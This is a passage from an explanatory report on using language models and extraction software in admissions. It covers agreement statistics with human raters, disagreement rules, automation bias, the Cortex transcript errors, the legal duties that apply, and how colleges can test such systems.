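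Applying this to colleges is an inference. At the policy school, AI essays appear to have lowered applicants' chances, so essays still mattered there. A college that trusts essays less could also turn to letters, activities, tests or interviews. A freelancer's reputation score records that person's own work, so it is more like a GPA than a school's name. A reader could give more weight to Carla's grades without caring more about where she earned them.

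A language model might not reduce the essay's weight at all. If a rubric assigns 20% of the score to the essay, the essay will keep counting for 20% even if it reveals little about the applicant.

Even if readers give essays less weight, applicants like Carla won't necessarily lose. Essay topics correlated more strongly with family income than SAT scores did, and at Ivy-Plus colleges the richest applicants had an advantage in non-academic ratings but not in academic ones. More weight on grades could therefore help Carla, while more weight on Ashby Hall's reputation would help Owen. But if readers discount her essay, they may also discount her explanation of what Tarrow Creek lacked.

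### Interviews, supervised writing and graded schoolwork

Colleges can ask for evidence that is harder to produce with a chatbot. Interviews, such as Caltech's recorded ones about research, require applicants to explain their ideas themselves. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) similarly suggests adding an oral defence to written exams to test understanding and authorship. The main obstacle is time, since 20-minute interviews with 20,000 applicants would take nearly 6,700 hours. A college could interview only applicants near the cut-off, but it would have to identify them using the scores it already doubts.

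Supervised writing shows what applicants can do without help. The GRE, for example, gives them 30 minutes to write about a set topic. *Machine-Assisted Grading* recommends treating the essay score as performance on a limited task under time pressure, not as a measure of general writing ability. A college would also learn little about Carla's circumstances from a timed essay, and she might have to pay a fee and travel to a test centre.

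A college could instead ask for schoolwork with the teacher's marks and comments. Submitting it costs applicants almost nothing, and the marks and comments show what their school expects. But students can use AI for homework too, and teachers differ in how strictly they mark and how much time they have for comments. Several pieces from different years, including some written in class, would be more convincing than one polished paper.

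A college may not need an essay to learn about an applicant's circumstances. It could ask Carla on the application form which advanced courses her school did not offer and how many hours a week she worked. A chatbot can do little to improve a short factual answer, and staff could check her answer about courses against the school profile.

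## Human checks, errors and legal duties

Virginia Tech, UNC-Chapel Hill and Purdue leave the final admissions decision to a person. This protects the applicant only if that person notices the software's errors, and some are much easier to notice than others.

### How far language models and people agree

Researchers often measure agreement between two sets of essay scores with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

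kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if the scores are identical and 0 if they agree no better than chance. The formula squares each difference between scores, so one four-point disagreement counts as much as sixteen one-point disagreements.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and recorded kappa, a measure of agreement, for 38 of them, with values from 0.00 to 0.97. The reviewers did not calculate an overall average, partly because some studies reported only their best result. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now old, and 55 of the studies used language-learning tasks. A college therefore can't assume that a published figure for agreement between language models and people applies to its own essays.

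Agreement between models and human markers can also vary between institutions. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. The best method reached a kappa of 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. Average error was about three points higher at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and the different mix of strong and weak work explained only about an eighth of that gap.

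Human markers disagree with one another too. In an earlier study of British psychology degrees, the correlation between two markers' marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. The best single model's correlation with the human marks was within that range at Cambridge (0.67) but slightly below it at Nottingham (0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.43).

All three models gave marks that were closer together than the human marks. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only about 2.5 to 3 points on average. The models gave 11.6 points too many to work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 too few to first-class work (70 or above).

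Bunching alone would do little harm if a college used the scores only to rank essays, since the strongest essay would still come first. It matters more when the college adds essay scores to other scores. Suppose essays and grades are each meant to count for half, and human scores for both have a standard deviation of 10. If a model's essay scores have a standard deviation of 5, differences between essays change the total only half as much as differences between grades. Carla would get less credit for a strong essay, although nobody had changed the weights. In the British study, the models' marks had between 46% and 83% of the spread of human marks.

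Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each model, and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. The universities' full marking rubrics didn't improve any model's accuracy and raised Gemini's average error by about 1.3 points. Telling the models to counter the bunching didn't help either, and the best prompt differed between models. A rubric that describes observable behaviour, like Purdue's, may work better, but a college can't assume that a longer rubric produces more accurate scores.

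The models in this study were given no examples of marked work. Purdue's prompt included about nine, and Virginia Tech says it trained its system on past admission cycles, so their systems' judgments might be closer to people's. The universities would need to publish agreement figures to show this.

### What a disagreement rule can catch

Virginia Tech's rule, which calls in a second person when the two scores differ by more than two points, catches some errors and not others. Each score can be written as the score the essay deserves (*t*), plus an error that the person and the model share (*c*), plus an error of their own (*a* or *b*):

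person's score = *t* + *c* + *a*

model's score = *t* + *c* + *b*

difference = *a* − *b*

The shared error cancels out, so it can never trigger the rule, however large it is. The table gives three examples on a 12-point scale.

| What happens | Deserved score | Person | Model | Second reader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstands the essay | 9 | 9 | 6 | Yes |
| Both undervalue an essay about evening work | 9 | 7 | 7 | No |
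| The person sees the model's 6 first and gives 8 instead of 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | No |

The rule is still useful because it would often catch bunching, such as when a person gives an outstanding essay 12 and a model that avoids high scores gives it 9.

Adding more models does much less to reveal a shared error. In the British study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. The models agreed most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where their marks were furthest from the human ones. Averaging the three did not reliably beat the best single model. A majority vote among models is therefore weak evidence that a score is right.

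A college could instead have people review the files on which the software has low confidence. The Zucker School of Medicine does this, according to *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants*, a list by GradPilot, a company that reviews applicants' essays. Zucker's model recommends an interview or a rejection when its confidence is high and leaves the other applicants to people. This approach requires a reliable measure of confidence, and asking a language model to rate its own confidence may not provide one. Corsi and colleagues collected such ratings from all three of their models and found them uninformative.

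New York University's medical school has a model that sorts applicants into "invite", "hold" and "reject". It was trained on 14,555 applications and the decisions of 99 faculty screeners. Given one applicant whom the faculty had invited and one whom they hadn't, the model would rank the invited one higher about 83% of the time. It was least reliable at identifying the borderline applicants whom the faculty had put on hold, for whom a careful decision matters most. The equivalent figure for them was only 62% to 64%, where random guessing would score 50%.

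The school also ran a randomised trial in 2019 with about 3,700 applications, and found no significant difference between the shares of applicants that the model and the faculty recommended for interview. Similar shares do not show that they would choose the same applicants, since two readers can each choose 30 applicants out of 100 and have few in common. GradPilot cites a 2024 comparison from residency selection, which chooses new doctors for hospital training, where an AI system and a programme director agreed on only 7.3% of selections.

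### When people see the machine's score first

People who see a computer's suggestion before they form their own opinion tend to move towards it, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms along with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

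Admissions readers may be easier to sway than radiologists, because no later test shows which essay score was right, as a follow-up scan or biopsy can for a diagnosis. But they may also trust software less on essays than radiologists do on images. A college could test how much a model's score sways its readers by showing the score to a random half of them.

Automation bias also weakens a disagreement rule. If a reader moves a share *w* of the way towards the model's score, the recorded difference shrinks to

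(1 − *w*) × (*a* − *b*)

With *w* at one half, a real disagreement of four points shrinks to two, so nobody else reads the essay. The smaller gap would also make the model look more accurate than it is. The later results for GRADE, the Texas PhD system, had this problem because reviewers could see its score before giving their own.

The remedy is to have readers record a score before they see the software's. But they then have to read the whole essay, so the college saves only the second reader's time. Purdue's coordinator, who averaged 12 seconds per applicant, would not have had time to do this.

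People working alone also miss things. *Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership* cites an analysis of more than 6,400 residency applications in which nearly half did not receive holistic review, possibly in part because of the burden of review. A college could reduce both risks by using the model only to add readings. If a person scored an essay low and the model scored it high, a second person would read it, but a low score from the model would never shorten anyone's review.

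### Wrong grades in Cortex

A person who can overrule a score may still rely on wrong facts. In autumn 2025, this became a concern for American medical students applying for residencies through a service run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). From July 2025, the AAMC gave all the service's residency programmes free access to Cortex, a review platform made by Thalamus. The AAMC said Cortex cut screening time by an average of 50%.

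Cortex organises transcripts, personal statements and letters into dashboards. Programmes build their own scorecards, and the software does not generate rank lists, according to Ahmed, Krane and colleagues (2026) in *AI Transforms Otolaryngology*.

One Cortex feature deals with grades from clerkships, which are hospital placements in subjects such as surgery. Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, and among schools that award "honors", the share of students who receive it ranges from 5% to 99.9%. Cortex copies each grade from the transcript and adds a percentile so that reviewers can compare students from different schools. In its description of the method, Thalamus said it had used a language model to standardise course names and grading distributions, and that the results would "reduce the burden of manual transcript review".

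Soon after the season opened, users reported wrong grades. Thalamus' *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), posted on 6 October, acknowledged errors in some extracted grades. It said the original transcripts were intact and that programmes could not use the extracted grades to filter, sort or automatically reject applicants. It also advised applicants not to contact programmes about their transcripts.

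Ten days later, Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) attributed the errors to the software that converts images of text into characters, which had misread poor-quality or misaligned documents. The company said this was not an "AI hallucination". It ran the problem transcripts through three ChatGPT models, also extracted grades from each medical school's evaluation letter, and compared the results with a set of about 20,000 grades. It reported accuracy above 99.3% after these changes.

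The evaluation letter is probably a better check than the extra models. Three models from one company may all misread the same smudged line, but the letter is a separate document that usually gives the grade.

Even an error rate of 0.7% can reach many applicants, because each has several grades. With seven grades per applicant and independent errors, the share of applicants with at least one wrong grade is

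1 − 0.993⁷ ≈ 4.8%

Errors probably cluster on badly scanned transcripts, so they would affect fewer applicants than if they were spread evenly, but some applicants would have several. An applicant may apply to dozens of programmes, and every one that uses Cortex could display the same wrong grade. Eighty readers copying grades by hand would also make mistakes, but they would not all make the same one.

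A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of failure. Thalamus checks precision, the share of displayed grades that are right, and recall, the share of grades on the transcripts that the software finds and copies correctly. Suppose 100 transcripts contain 700 grades, and the software displays 560, of which 554 are right. Precision is 99%, but recall is 79%. Reviewers spend extra time opening the transcript when a grade is missing, but a wrong grade can mislead a reviewer who sees no reason to open it.

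### Whether reviewers caught the errors

Thalamus' main evidence that the errors did applicants little harm was that faculty had found the correct grade in every reported case. The company had received 10 reports of inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer inquiries. But people report an error only if they notice it, usually by checking the transcript. If Cortex showed 100 wrong grades and reviewers checked 10 of them, the company would hear of at most 10, and reviewers would have found the correct grade in all of those.

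The company also said that reviewers routinely open the original documents for other reasons. That would catch many errors, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise to reduce manual review, because the more time the extracted grades save, the less often people see the originals.

Only about 10% of residency programmes had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants by mid-October, which limited the possible harm at that point. Thalamus did not email every applicant, because it wanted to avoid "unnecessary panic". It held a webinar with 190 medical school representatives, planned another for applicants, and apologised to those who thought wider communication would have helped.

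Programmes repeatedly rejected one applicant, Chad Markey, who tried to reverse-engineer Cortex to find out why, according to Futurism's summary of a Wired investigation. He had good grades from an Ivy League medical school and at least 10 published papers. His file labelled his three leaves of absence for an autoimmune disease "voluntary". In his tests, applications with voluntary leave scored lower than those that described the medical circumstances.

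Thalamus denied using an algorithm to score or rank any applicants that season. Markey's experiments did not show what any programme saw, and only five of the 82 programmes he applied to confirmed that they did not use Cortex. After he emailed programmes directly, 10 made offers, presumably of interviews. This suggests that some had overlooked a strong applicant, but neither Markey nor the public can tell whether the software or tired human reviewers were responsible.

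An article in the medical journal Laryngoscope documented "persistent errors" in Cortex. GradPilot calls the article a peer-reviewed audit, while Futurism calls it an editorial. Neither reports an error rate to compare with the company's 99.3% figure.

Thalamus still offers the feature. Its product page, *Cortex Application Screening*, lists transcript normalisation and advertises accuracy above 95%, though that figure may also cover other data. If the figure applied to each grade, up to about 30% of applicants with seven grades could have at least one error. The company has also discussed having medical schools send grades directly as data, which would address the cause of the errors because software would no longer have to read grades from scans.

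### Wrong facts and questionable judgements

If Cortex shows "pass" where the transcript says "honors", the applicant can quickly prove the mistake, but only if they can see the entry. Thalamus promised a portal where applicants and schools could check and confirm the extracted grades, starting with the season that opened in July 2026. *AI Is Already Screening Your Residency Application*, an article by the tutoring company Elite Medical Prep, summarises a commentary in the medical journal JAMA that recommended giving applicants access to the data AI produces about them.

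An applicant can't prove that the percentile next to an honors grade from their school should be the 85th and not the 70th, because the percentile depends on the method used to calculate it. Some programmes thought that Cortex's percentiles should match those in the medical school's letter, but Thalamus had not designed them to. The commentary also describes badges for "academic career interest", based on personal statements, and scores for leadership or "fit". If applicants saw these, they would dispute them, and no document could settle the disagreement.

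The label "voluntary" on Markey's leave was technically correct, but a reader or program may have misinterpreted it. A correction form with only "right" and "wrong" as options would not have helped him, but a box for a one-line explanation might have.

Carla could correct a factual error, such as the software recording her weighted average as unweighted or listing 14 AP courses at Tarrow Creek instead of four. But if a model rated the rigour of her courses 6 out of 10, she could not show that it should be 8. She would need a person to reassess the courses using published criteria, without seeing the first rating.

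American law gives rejected applicants little help with factual errors or unfair evaluations. FERPA, the main federal law on student records, lets students inspect and challenge records at a college they attend, but it doesn't cover applicants who never enrolled. European Union data protection law lets people see their personal data and have factual errors corrected, but it is much less useful for challenging an evaluation they merely consider unfair.

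### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes software intended to determine admission to educational institutions as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must make it possible for people to oversee them, and the Act mentions the danger that overseers will rely on the output automatically. Institutions that use such a system must tell applicants about it and assign trained people to oversee it. The Act exempts software that performs only a narrow procedural task, which might include copying grades into a database, but not if the software profiles people, for example by using their data to predict how well they will perform.

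The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027, so universities may not have to comply by the original date.

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination by colleges that receive federal money, including nearly all private ones. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against racial preferences still applies if a college uses a language model to score applications. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and a college may credit the courage or determination they describe. But the Court warned colleges not to use essays to restore the system it had struck down.

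The law is less settled on schools and ZIP codes, which can be proxies for race. Boston once filled most seats at its selective public schools by admitting the students with the best grades in each ZIP code. A parents' group sued, a federal appeals court upheld the plan in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The Justice Department took a stricter view in July 2025, in guidance that warned institutions against choosing areas or schools because of their racial makeup.

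A college's legal position therefore depends heavily on its purpose. That position is stronger if the college considers Tarrow Creek's four AP courses to see what Carla could have taken than if it picks ZIP codes to reach a racial target. When a college uses a language model, the prompt is part of the evidence of its purpose. Staff should write down why the model receives the school's name or the ZIP code, and remove either one if they can't give a reason.

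A model might also disadvantage a racial group without anyone intending it, for instance by adding points for well-known private schools. Lawyers call such an effect "disparate impact" when it is unjustified. Federal regulations long treated disparate impact as a violation of Title VI, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed the ban on disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. An applicant who suspects such an effect now has little recourse under Title VI without evidence of intent.

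The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts selection criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the criteria are necessary. A model that scores applicants lower for taking medical leave could conflict with this restriction, even if nobody intended that effect.

Federal investigators may use AI to analyse admissions data. *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that Harmeet Dhillon, who recently led the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, said in November 2026 that its staff were exploring this. Dhillon said that she had opened more than 100 investigations into universities, and that dozens now send data every quarter. The department also sued Harvard for admissions records, but a judge dismissed the case on 2 November because the government had not met procedural requirements. Dhillon pointed out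 that private groups can sue too, as Students for Fair Admissions did. If a college stores a model's scores and prompts, investigators or private litigants may eventually ask for them.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover educational enrolment and require notice and other rights from January 2027. They apply to for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, so they generally don't cover public and non-profit colleges. Colorado's 2024 AI law also covered enrolment decisions, but legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 so that they could reconsider it.

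California's definition of human involvement is useful even for colleges that its regulations don't cover. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reader who opens the transcript and can overrule the model would meet that definition, but one who approves a list of low scores without opening the files would not.

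### Testing a system before applicants depend on it

A college can test most of this on past applications before a model affects anyone. Extraction is the easiest part, because staff can compare each entry with the document. If they check 600 independently chosen grades and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.5%:

3 / 600 = 0.005

They should run this check separately for scanned transcripts, foreign transcripts and unusual grading scales. The average error rate can be low even when one format often produces errors, and a small school like Tarrow Creek may be the only one that uses that format.

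Staff can test how school names affect scores by changing only the school name in each file and scoring it again, using the exact prompt they plan to use with applicants. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, they can estimate the average effect to within about 0.08 points with 400 files. They should decide before the test how large an effect they will accept, and count how many applicants near the cut-off would have crossed it because of the name change. They can use the same files to compare a short rubric with a long one, since the longer one may not be better.

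Subgroup errors take more work to measure, because someone has to establish what the scores should have been. Two people could score past essays independently, without seeing the model's scores. Staff would then take the essays that both people rated highly and count how many the model rated low, separately for groups such as applicants with and without fee waivers. Suppose the model rates 10% of these essays low in one group and 15% in the other. With 200 highly rated essays in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, but with 700 it probably isn't.

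If people rate half of all essays highly, the readers need to score 2,800 essays to find 700 in each group. At two minutes per essay, two readers would need

2,800 × 2 × 2 / 60 ≈ 187 hours

That is little compared with the 8,000 hours Virginia Tech expects to save. The test would still not detect any bias that the two readers share with the model. To find that bias, the college needs to compare scores with how admitted students later did.

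Testing has to continue once the system is in use. Each year, people should score a random sample of essays, including essays on which the first reader and the model agreed, without seeing the model's scores. The college should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the rubric. Staff also need to agree in advance on what result would make them stop using the scores, because they will find that hard to decide in the middle of a busy season.

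Colleges should tell applicants before they apply which tasks the software performs. After the software processes a file, the college should show the applicant the extracted facts and allow about a week for corrections. Most applicants will have nothing to change, and staff can check a disputed entry against the transcript in a few minutes.

Appeals against judgements need tighter limits, because almost every rejected applicant could argue for a higher essay score. A college could accept an appeal if the applicant points to something in the file that seems to be missing from the summary or not reflected in the score. A new reader would then review the file without seeing the earlier score. If 2% of 40,000 rejected applicants appealed and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 267 hours. The college would also have to hold back a few places until it finished, because correcting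 an applicant's GPA in April wouldn't help them if the class had been filled in March.
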